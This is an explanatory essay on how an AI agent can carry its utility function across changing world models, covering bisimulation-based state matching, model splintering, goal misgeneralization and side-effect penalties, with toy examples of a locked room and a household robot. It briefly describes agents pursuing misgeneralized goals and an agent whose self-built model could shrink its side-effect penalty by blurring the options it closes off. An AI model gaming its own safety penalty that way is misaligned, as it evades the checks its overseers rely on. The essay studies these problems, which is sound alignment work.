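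An earlier self also can't have wanted anything in particular about a possibility that never occurred to it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent which becomes aware of new possibilities should form a new prior that includes them, then follow the policy that, according to that prior, it should have committed to. They apply this to Alice, who makes commitments and only later thinks of the possibility that the predictor is crazy. She could keep judging her commitments by her old prior, but they think she should use the one she would have had if she had been aware of the possibility all along.

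The difference can be large. Suppose that a crazy predictor gives the \$10,000 to people who would refuse, and that Alice now thinks she should have put the chance of a crazy predictor at 60%. Under her old prior, paying averages 5,050 and refusing averages 100, so she should pay. Under the revised one, paying averages $50 + 0.4 \cdot 5{,}000 = 2{,}050$ and refusing averages $100 + 0.6 \cdot 5{,}000 = 3{,}100$, so she should refuse.

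To revise her prior this way, Alice has to add the new hypothesis without adding the evidence that the coin landed heads. If she included everything she now knows, she would be updating, and would refuse even a predictor she was sure was sane. She therefore needs to know what she used to believe and which of her later discoveries were new ideas rather than new evidence. An agent that overwrites its old probabilities when it adopts a new world model can no longer tell the two apart.

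## Using untaken actions to match states between world models

Even if an agent keeps its old probabilities, it can't apply its old utility function to a new world model until it knows which new states correspond to which old ones. De Blanc's 2011 method finds this correspondence by comparing how the two models respond to every available action, including those the agent will never take.

### From four cells to five

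De Blanc worked with *finite state models*. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and that state produces an observation. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ lists the probability of each next state, with one column for each current state. Another matrix, $A$, lists the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, which have the same actions and observations.

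A programmer writes the utility function $U$ for the old states by hand. To extend $U$ to the new states, the method looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map can assign one new state to several old ones with different probabilities, and the new state's utility, written $U \circ \phi$, is then the average of their utilities weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc wanted the map to depend on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. If the models are identical apart from names, the map should match their states exactly, and if the models are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact.

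A second map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in a new state, one translates the state into the old model, applies $T_0^x$ there and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x$$

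This is bisimulation with approximate matches in place of exact ones. De Blanc measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly a distribution $q$ predicts results that actually follow $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions agree and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The method then chooses the two maps that minimize

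$$\sum_{x \in M}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

where $M$ is the set of all the agent's actions. (The last two terms follow the paper's explanation in words, because its printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes do not fit.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs was:

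| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| Left end | Left end |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second (50%) or third (50%) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Right end | Right end |

The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, which seems right. The simulation is only approximate, though. Moving right from the new third cell leads to the fourth, but simulating this move in the old model and translating back gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%.

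The corridor is an easy test because the agent can see when it has reached the right end, so observations alone are enough to translate this utility function. The method needs the transitions only for the middle cells, which look alike. If the programmer had assigned the utility of 1 to the old third cell, the new fourth cell would get 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, and these values would depend on where the agent would end up if it moved from each cell.

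The sum gives every action the same weight in every state. Once the agent has reached the right end, it has no reason to move left again, but the results of moving left still count as much as the results of moving right.

### Matching the locked room

The locked room shows how untaken actions help match states. Suppose the old model has three states: *free* (in the room with the door unlocked), *confined* (in the room with the door bolted) and *outside*. The resident can stay or try the door. Staying never changes the state. Trying the door takes a free resident outside and changes nothing in the other two states. The new model also has three states: outside, and two states in the room labeled only A and B. The room looks the same in A and B, but trying the door works in A and fails in B.

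Outside looks different, so it is easy to match. That leaves two ways of pairing the other states one to one:

| Map | A | B | Divergence for "stay" | Divergence for "try the door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Free | Confined | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | Confined | Free | 0 | Infinite |

If the method counted only staying, the maps would tie, because one state that never changes can simulate another perfectly. Their scores differ once the method also counts trying the door. The swapped map translates A as "confined" and predicts that the resident will remain in the room, but the resident gets out. The divergence is infinite only because the doors in the example are perfectly reliable. If unlocked doors jammed once in a hundred tries and bolted doors gave way once in a hundred, the swapped map would score about 18 and the correct one would still score 0.

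Suppose the old utility function gives 10 to a free evening and 6 to a confined one. The correct map then gives 10 to A and 6 to B, and the swapped map reverses these values. So even if nobody touches the door during an evening in A, the value of that evening depends on what would have happened if somebody had. A trace-only function gives both old states 10, so it gives 10 to A and B under either map.

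Starting probabilities can sometimes break the tie. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies similar maps between world models, and also requires them to preserve the probability of starting in each state. If the old model starts in the free state with a probability of 80% and the new one starts in A with the same probability, the swapped map fails this requirement, so it can be ruled out without considering what the door would do. But if both starting states are equally likely, both maps pass. And if the agent has changed its mind about how often people bolt the door, the starting probabilities may favor the wrong map.

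### Ignoring what the agent never does

A resident who always stays might reasonably object to counting the door. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, raised a similar objection to bisimulation in reinforcement learning, where bisimilar states must also earn the same reward for each action. Castro called this pessimistic because a terrible action that no sensible agent would choose can prevent two states from being bisimilar.

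The alternative is *policy-relative* bisimulation, which compares only the average reward and the average transitions under a given policy $\pi$. Both kinds can be turned into distances. If actions have certain results, let $N(s,a)$ be the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, $R(s,a)$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a policy that picks one action in each state, the distances are

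$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big(|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, d(N(s,a), N(t,a))\big)$$
$$d^\pi(s,t) = |R(s,\pi(s)) - R(t,\pi(t))| + \gamma\, d^\pi(N(s,\pi(s)), N(t,\pi(t)))$$

Suppose each step of staying in the room earns 1, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best plan in either room state is to stay forever, which is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$. The distance between *outside* and *confined* is also 10, since their rewards differ by 1 at every step of staying. After one step, trying the door puts a free resident outside and leaves a confined one confined, so the full distance between *free* and *confined* is $0.9 \cdot 10 = 9$. For a policy of always staying, the distance between *free* and *confined* is 0, and the two states merge.

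The merged model is good enough to predict how this resident will fare, because two states can't differ in value under $\pi$ by more than $d^\pi$, as Castro proved. But it isn't good enough if the resident's plans may change. If a concert starts outside and each step there becomes worth 2, a free resident can get $0.9 \cdot 20 = 18$ by leaving, while a confined one still gets 10. The merged model can't represent this difference because it has only one state for the room.

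Full bisimulation doesn't preserve every branch either, because it compares rewards and ignores how states look. If staying outside had earned 1 per step from the beginning, *free* and *confined* would have been bisimilar, and a model reduced this way would have left out the lock even before the concert began.

We can't use either distance to decide whether the locked evening should score less. If staying earns 10 in the free state and 6 in the confined one, even the policy-relative distance between them is greater than zero. It is zero only if we have already decided that the lock makes no difference to the reward.

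Many researchers use policy-relative distances because they avoid the need to evaluate every action, as *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) explains. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual method, which trains a neural network so that the distance between two states in its internal representation matches their policy-relative distance. For a resident who always stays and earns the same either way, this training would push *free* and *confined* towards the same point.

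Averaging over a policy can also hide differences between actions that the agent does take. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In each state, the agent tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The action with reward 1 differs between the states, but the average reward is the same, so the distance between the states is 0. Zhang and colleagues instead average the differences between the rewards of individual actions, which separates the states.

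A new world model may also name its actions differently, so under *lax* bisimulation any action in one state can match any action in the other. In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) turn such distances into a version of the earlier game between a challenger and a defender, in which the defender responds with the closest available action. If the challenger tries the door in the free state, no action in the confined state matches it, so this version also distinguishes the states. Zurek and colleagues extend the distances to cases where later rewards count in full. The distance between *free* and *confined* then becomes infinite, because the challenger gains a point at every step forever. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers comparisons between states in two different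 models, which a translator needs.

### The smallest model that keeps the door

Storing every branch takes memory, so it is useful to know how far a model can shrink without losing any predictions. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies this for simulated worlds in which engineers test AI agents before release. The engineers don't know what an agent will do, so the simulation has to respond correctly to every sequence of actions. The paper proves that a way of merging states preserves these responses if and only if it is a bisimulation.

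They also found a unique smallest model among the *predictive* ones, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the agent's history provides. It merges two histories only if they lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. Any predictive model with the same behaviour can be reduced to it, so a translator could use it to match the states of two predictive models that look nothing alike but make the same predictions.

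If the resident of the locked room can hear the bolt, histories with and without the noise lead to different predictions about the door, so the smallest predictive model keeps them separate even if nobody tries the handle. If the bolt is silent, the locked and unlocked evenings have the same history and must share one state, in which the door would open with a probability of, say, 80%. The model still represents the branch where someone tries the handle, but it no longer records whether the door is locked on a given evening. A utility function that gave the unlocked evening 10 and the locked one 6 can now only give both the weighted average, 9.2.

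A model that covers only what the agent does can be much smaller. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden coin. One action tosses it again, another leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. An agent that kept leaving the coin alone could keep gathering evidence, so a model that covers every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always tosses again after at most two rounds of waiting, six states are enough. Five of them describe what can happen under this policy. The sixth is a failure state, which the model enters when given an action the agent would not take at that point, and never leaves.

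For a resident who always stays, such a model returns "failure" for any query about the door, whether or not the resident heard the bolt. The model merges the two histories even if the old utility function scored them differently, because it compares observations and ignores rewards. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact representation learned from an agent's own experience may be of this kind. The untaken branches could then be missing from the agent's model before anyone tries to translate its values.

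Even when both models cover every action, a good map between them may not exist. Cifuentes proved that some simple patterns of behaviour have implementations with no approximate map between them, although de Blanc had expected two models of the same reality to resemble each other. However, for the smallest predictive models, under certain conditions, a small difference in behaviour implies only a small error in the map. Errors from successive maps at most add up, so if an agent changes its model ten times and each map is off by at most 0.01 at any step, the combined map is off by at most 0.1.

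### Branches that nobody has tested

An agent has had the least opportunity to check what its model predicts about untaken actions. A resident who has stayed in every evening has seen thousands of quiet hours but has never seen the door open. If the new model wrongly predicts that trying the door works in B and fails in A, the wrong map scores 0 and the correct map gets an infinitely bad score. A guess about something that never happened would then reverse the values of evenings that the resident knows very well.

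Giving less weight to untested actions does not solve the problem. The maps tie on everything else, so even a tiny weight on the door decides between them. It is better to weight both possibilities by their probability. If the agent is 70% sure that the door opens in A, then A is worth $0.7 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 6 = 8.8$ and B is worth 7.2. This fits de Blanc's expectation that a real agent would spread its belief over many models, each with its own translated utility function. The agent could also try the handle before it translates anything, if it doesn't mind the risk of ending up outside.

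Capable agents may also know more about untaken actions than their behaviour shows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that accepts many different goals, each a series of up to $n$ steps to complete in order. Its chance of reaching any goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. By offering the agent pairs of goals and seeing which one it pursues, an observer can work out the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

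$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has even odds, an agent that does at least half as well as possible on 51-step goals must have learned the transition's probability to within about 0.14. So a resident who always stays inside may still have an accurate model of the door, provided they would manage to get outside if asked.

Richens and colleagues also proved limits to this guarantee. An observer can learn nothing about the transitions from an agent that handles only goals for the next moment, and agents with longer plans can still be ignorant of rare events. Their proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and that every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover a silent bolt or a room that nobody can leave.

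### Rewards that behaviour does not reveal

So far the old utility function has assigned a definite value to every state, as one written by hand would. But engineers often infer an agent's rewards from a person's behaviour, which gives little evidence about states the person never reaches. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown about the rewards even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

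Suppose an observer knows that a free resident always stays because this is the best policy, and that staying earns 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$. If trying the door earns nothing in itself, each step outside could earn anything below about 1.11, including minus a million. Each step outside could also earn 100, as long as trying the door earns less than −890. Skalse and colleagues describe rewards in unvisited states as effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to be low enough that leaving does not become the better choice.

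None of this affects the observer's advice to a resident who starts in the same room and faces the same door. It matters once the world, or the model of it, changes. Suppose the door opens on 80% of tries, and compare two guesses about what the resident gets from trying it:

| | Door opens | Door sticks | Average if it opens 80% of the time | Average if it opens 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
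| First guess | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Second guess | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |

Behaviour in the old house can't distinguish the guesses, because both give the same average there. If the hinges rust and the door opens on only 20% of tries, their averages differ widely. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, an inferred reward function can fit all the old data and still give any average in the new conditions. This assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an action. If they depend only on the state and the action, the two guesses in the table are impossible and this source of ambiguity disappears.

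Even a perfect map between states would not help here, because the number it carried over would still be arbitrary. More varied data might help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If an observer could establish that trying the door is worth 8 on average in the first house and 2 in the second, only the first guess would fit, and the observer would have learned what a stuck door is worth by making that branch happen more often.

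### Telling a state apart without valuing the difference

De Blanc's method doesn't use the utility function to choose $\phi$, so an actualist can use the method without valuing unrealized branches, as the translator did when identifying the study by its door.

This defence works best if other evidence can overrule the branches. In that example, the agent's old model had the study opening onto the hall and the other room, which looked the same, opening onto the garden. Suppose the model had the doors the wrong way round, so a match based on them transfers the study's value of 10 to the other room. Suppose the agent then finds a floor plan that shows which room was the study. An agent that used the doors only to identify the room will move the 10 back to the study, while one that wanted a room opening onto the hall will leave it where it is.

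Under De Blanc's rule that only structure counts, the first agent could not make this correction, because the word "study" on a floor plan is just a label. The agent would keep choosing the room that opens onto the hall, as if it had valued that all along. The programmer could avoid this by including the floor plan in the model's observations, so that the two rooms no longer look alike.

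## When an old concept splits in cases that never occur

Some concepts in an old world model have no single counterpart in the new one. A floor plan can correct a mistake about which room was the study, because both models contain a study. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives temperature as an example of a concept that splits. The old idea of a hot day became two ideas, a quantity that physicists define by energy and entropy, and the way heat feels. Before the two diverged, nobody who wanted a warm room had to say which one they wanted.

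Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. Extending the old concept to the new model is *concept extrapolation*. If the concept is part of a goal, the goal may break down too, which is *value splintering*. Extending the goal is *value extrapolation*.

### Features, environments and refinements

Armstrong writes a model as $M = \{F, E, Q\}$. $F$ is the set of features, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas. $E$ is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. $Q$ is a probability distribution used to predict some facts about an environment from others, as the ideal gas law predicts pressure from temperature, volume and the amount of gas.

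A second model $M^*$ *refines* $M$ if it covers everything that $M$ covers and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map $q$ takes environments in $M^*$ back to environments in $M$. For example, a more accurate gas law takes account of the size of the molecules, so "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and $q$ sends both back to "a litre of gas". The map need not apply to every environment in $M^*$, since $M^*$ may allow combinations that $M$ could not describe.

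A *refactoring* of an old reward function $R$ is a new function $R^*$ that agrees with it wherever the map applies:

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

Many functions pass this test. For example, if all the old environments came before 2050, a function that reverses its values in 2050 also passes. Armstrong therefore looks for *natural* refactorings, which extend the old function in a simple way. If there is only one natural refactoring, the function carries over. If there are none, or several that disagree, the refinement has splintered the function.

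The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the world constantly produces new features. The Bitcoin blockchain, for example, reaches a new length almost every day, and a person's values could in principle flip at any length. Armstrong agreed that models splinter all the time. He thought one could ignore extensions that flip for no reason, partly because they are more complicated and partly because people say they don't want their values to behave like that. Those reasons rule out the function that reverses in 2050, but they don't help to choose between two equally simple extensions when a reasonable person could hold either.

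### Two meanings of "free to leave"

Suppose a housekeeper scores the resident's evenings. Her old model has the feature "free to leave", and her utility function gives an evening 10 if the resident is free to leave and 6 if not. Her new model replaces that feature with two, "the door is unlocked" and "nobody would stop the resident from going". On 800 past evenings, the door was unlocked and nobody would have stopped the resident. On another 200, the owner of the house bolted the door and sat in the hall, ready to turn the resident back.

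| Door unlocked | Nobody would stop the resident | Past evenings | $R_{\text{door}}$ | $R_{\text{people}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 800 | 10 | 10 |
| No | No | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The map $q$ takes the first row to "free to leave" and the second to "not free to leave", and it doesn't apply to the other two. Both functions, and any weighted average of them, are therefore refactorings of the old one. They agree on all 1,000 past evenings and would agree on any more of the same kind, so we can't tell from past data which of them the housekeeper valued.

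The last two rows describe evenings that could have happened. If the bolt had broken, the owner would have left the door unlocked and stood guard. If the owner had gone out after bolting the door, a neighbour would have opened it on request. Someone who gave the locked evening a 6 because the resident had no way out will choose $R_{\text{people}}$, and someone who simply dislikes bolts will choose $R_{\text{door}}$. A trace-only scorer gives all four kinds of evening 10, so this choice doesn't arise.

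Whether the function has splintered also depends on which cases are possible in the new model. If $Q$ gives the last two rows zero probability, the two functions agree on every evening that can happen. Those rows might have zero probability in a model that covers only the household's present habits, but not in one that covers every action open to the housekeeper, because she could hire a guard tomorrow.

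Changing a model in stages can hide a split. Suppose the housekeeper's old model recorded only the door. She moves to a house where guards sometimes stand at unlocked doors, and she keeps scoring by the door because her model has no other feature. When she later adds guards to the model, the natural extension is still to score by the door, so she never has to choose between two natural extensions. If she had moved straight from the first house to the final model, she would have noticed that the door and the guard had always gone together in that house. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the one in which the agent learned its values, not only with the one just before it.

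### Waiting for a separating case

One policy is to leave the split unresolved until a case separates the two features. This can save a lot of work. Ten yes-or-no features that have always agreed can combine in 1,024 ways, but 1,022 of those combinations have never occurred, and most of them may never matter.

New cases also help show where a concept splits. Armstrong describes a program that learns from pictures of one digit above another. A picture of two zeros has the label "zero", and a picture of two ones has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could use any curve or corner of either digit. If it is then given unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If the new pictures instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the useful distinction is between left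 and right.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this policy in a simple video game. In training, the agent got a reward for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level, so it earned the same rewards whether its goal was "get the coin" or "go right". The researchers then placed coins at random and gave the agent no further rewards. Their proprietary algorithm used the start of 50 new levels to produce two hypotheses about the reward, which matched the two goals. One version of the agent pursued the average of both. For another version, a person looked at two pictures and picked the right hypothesis.

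| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Hypothesis picked by a person | 71.70% |

Unlike the standard agent, the last agent also practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, so practice may explain part of its lead. But its behaviour suggests that its goal had changed too. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the last agent turned back for the coin.

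The housekeeper is in a harder position than the game agent, which could see the coin. A guard out of sight in the corridor leaves no sign on a quiet evening, so if the resident reads until eleven, a separating case can come and go without the housekeeper noticing.

Also, the researchers placed the coins, whereas the housekeeper's own plans help determine which evenings occur. Suppose the owner insists that the resident stay in tonight. The housekeeper can bolt the door, or leave it unlocked and hire a guard at a cost of 1.

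| Utility function | Bolt | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{door}}$ | 6 | 9 |
| $R_{\text{people}}$ | 6 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 6 | 7 |

She has to decide how much to value a guarded evening before one happens, because she needs that value to decide whether to arrange one. If she uses $R_{\text{people}}$, she bolts the door and the guarded evening never occurs, whereas if she uses $R_{\text{door}}$, it occurs only because she has already decided how to value it. An agent that plans well will tend to seek out separating cases that its utility function overvalues, so a careless guess about their value can do more damage than their past rarity would suggest.

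She could instead be cautious and use whichever function gives the lower value. The guarded evening is then worth 5 after the cost of the guard, so she bolts the door again. Armstrong suggests other conservative methods, such as adding the logarithms of the candidate values, which favours plans that do reasonably well on both. Suppose one candidate counts evenings with an unlocked door and the other counts evenings when nobody would stop the resident. Five of each then beats nine of one and one of the other, because $5 \times 5$ is more than $9 \times 1$. Armstrong acknowledges that such methods work badly when the candidates are direct opposites. He also mentions avoiding cases that would blur an important concept, but an agent that does this in effect gives those cases a low value.

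### Settling the split in advance

The other policy is to find separating cases early and decide what they are worth. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a version of this for agents that learn from rewards. In one test, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose one maze in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward, and ordinary training may be too imprecise to correct such a small loss.

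Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between what an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose mazes that all have the cheese away from the corner, which raises the loss from 0.001 to as much as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best possible result on any mix of mazes from the same set. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in.

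In two of the three test environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret methods usually needed fewer such levels. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score in each, worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But a weaker version, which had to estimate the best score, did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment. And when training contained no separating levels, the methods could succeed only if their edits could create some.

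Designers may not have to train an agent on every case that separates two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of the coin experiment, an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

These methods assume that somebody can reward the agent correctly in the separating cases. This is easy in the cheese example, since the designers know they want the mouse to find the cheese. A simulation could show the housekeeper an unlocked door with a guard behind it, but she would still have to judge whether the evening deserves a 10 or a 6. She can do so at once if she has always cared about the resident having a way out, but if she has never thought about it, choosing a score will partly create the value that the score is supposed to measure.

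Someone also has to think of the right distinction. Armstrong sees asking people to choose between extensions as a stopgap for current systems, and says most of the difficulty is getting a good extension onto the list of candidates. If the designers of a simulation never separate guards from bolts, an adversary can't vary them separately.

The housekeeper can combine the two policies by settling the split when one of her plans depends on it. Suppose she thinks $R_{\text{door}}$ and $R_{\text{people}}$ are equally likely to be what she valued, and that an hour's thought would tell her which. Without thinking, she hires the guard and expects 7. If she thinks first, half the time she hires the guard and gets 9, and half the time she bolts the door and gets 6, for an average of 7.5. The hour is worth spending if the loss from spending it is less than 0.5. On evenings when she isn't considering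 a guard, she can leave the question open.

### Penalties that count reachable states

This compromise works because most of the housekeeper's decisions do not depend on the split. Under some objectives she is less able to wait, because every decision depends on many branches, most of which will never happen.

A well-known example comes from work on side effects. An agent that gets a reward for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way if nobody thought to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty for closing off possibilities. Let $s_t$ be the current state and $s'_t$ the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step. In the simplest version, $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty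 is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the weight given to side effects. The full version also discounts states that take longer to reach and allows for delayed effects.

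Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocked the agent's way, and taking the shortest route meant pushing it into a corner from which nothing could move it. A penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state failed because any move of the box was irreversible and incurred the maximum penalty. With a penalty averaged over all states, the agent took the longer route and kept the box out of the corner.

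But the average depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose a household robot can be in the study, hall, kitchen or garden, and its model has one state for each. The robot can brick up the only way to the garden, which makes the garden state unreachable. Now suppose we refine the model by splitting one of the four states in two.

| World model | States | States lost | Penalty |
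|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Garden split into lawn and orchard | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Kitchen split into kitchen and pantry | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |

Suppose the wall saves 3 in heating and $\beta$ is 10. Under the original model, building it is worth $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so the robot builds it. Splitting the garden or the kitchen into two states changes this value, even though the house and the wall stay the same. If the garden is split, the wall is worth $3 - 4 = -1$ and the robot leaves the way open. If the kitchen is split, the wall is worth $3 - 2 = 1$ and the robot builds it.

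Some refinements cause no problem. Suppose the new model also tracks whether a lamp is on, and the robot can switch it from anywhere. Every place then becomes two states, so the wall removes two states out of eight and the penalty stays at 1/4. The problem comes from refining some parts of the world more than others, as people usually do when they learn more about a subject.

A robot that discovers an orchard may have learned that the garden is worth more, but the penalty would rise just as much if the model only split the garden into a north half and a south half. Using the unique smallest predictive model described earlier would not prevent this, since a robot that can see where it is standing will keep the two halves separate.

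### Who chooses the weights

Krakovna and colleagues noted that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggested giving each state a weight $w_s$ in the sum, which an agent could learn from human feedback. Weights can also protect the penalty from refinement if the new states share the weight of the old state they came from:

$$\sum_{s^*:\, q(s^*) = s} w_{s^*} = w_s$$

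The garden had a weight of 1/4, so the lawn and the orchard can have 1/8 each. Walling off both then carries a penalty of 1/4, as before, and splitting the kitchen changes nothing.

This rule preserves every judgment the robot could make with the old model, but the new model requires new ones. If the robot walls off only the orchard, the penalty is 1/8 with equal shares, but it could be anything from 0 to 1/4 with other shares that obey the rule. The weights have split in the same way as "free to leave". This time the robot can't wait for a case that separates the options, because it needs the orchard's weight to evaluate any plan that affects the orchard, even if nobody will ever go there.

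Even if every state gets the same weight, whoever draws the boundaries between states sets the weights. Asking people for weights brings in their disagreements about the value of freedom. An owner who never goes outdoors might give the garden a weight of 0.05, and a resident who loves it might give it 0.6. With $\beta$ still at 10, the wall is worth 2.5 by the owner's weights and $-3$ by the resident's.

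An agent that builds its own model could change the penalty without anybody deciding to. If the robot's model split the kitchen into seven states, one for each cupboard, the penalty for losing the garden would fall to 1/10. Training that favoured low penalties might therefore favour models that are detailed about the options the agent keeps open and vague about the ones it closes off. The sharing rule prevents this, as long as somebody fixes the original weights first.

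Another approach replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions and penalizes changes in how well the agent could do on each. Krakovna and colleagues also tested this measure, called *attainable utility*, and it handled the box equally well. If every function gives the lawn and the orchard the reward it used to give the garden, splitting the garden doesn't affect the penalty. But somebody has to choose the functions, and one that rewards being "free to leave" can splinter like the housekeeper's. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the idea to language-model agents, with chosen scoring functions in place of rewards. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the target.

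### Counting goals instead of states

Recent proposals measure what people could do, where the reachability penalty measures what the agent could do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed an objective for AI systems based on the goals that humans could attain. If $C_g$ is a discounted probability that a person would attain goal $g$ if they had it, their power is

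$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that favours goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has a power of $\log_2 k$ bits. If the only goals are to be in the room and to be in the hall, and we ignore the short delay in walking there, the resident has 1 bit of power with the door unlocked and 0 bits with it bolted, whether or not anybody tries the handle. This makes the objective branch-dependent. Heitzig and Potham worked out its consequences in theory and left experiments for later work.

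Refinement affects this measure too. If each place in the house is a separate goal for the resident and all four are within reach, losing the garden reduces the resident's power from $\log_2 4$ to $\log_2 3$, a loss of 0.42 bits. If the garden counts as two goals, the loss is $\log_2 5 - \log_2 3 = 0.74$ bits, and if the kitchen does, it is 0.32 bits. The loss changes because an axiom makes every goal on the list count equally. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong, and warn that both could lead to "wishful thinking". They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, which would let designers divide one goal's weight between its parts.

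An older measure, *empowerment*, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the future state of the world. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reliably bring about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires researchers who compare the empowerment of different systems to report how finely they divide the results and to use the same division for every system. This makes comparisons fair, but an agent that has just adopted a finer model needs to know how to change the division.

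*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) shows that features an agent's actions can't affect make no difference to which actions empowerment selects. Splitting the garden into "garden in rain" and "garden in sun" would therefore leave the selected actions unchanged, but splitting it into lawn and orchard might change them.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) deals with a related problem in agents that edit their own models. Plain empowerment counts two versions of a model as different results even if they lead to the same behaviour. The paper proposes comparing versions only by which goals the agent achieves with them. In the house example, the same approach would merge the north and south halves of the garden if no goal on the list distinguished them. To apply it to the housekeeper's evenings, the designers would first have to decide whether an unlocked door and a way out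 past the guard are one goal or two.

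## When the new world model says the other branches are real

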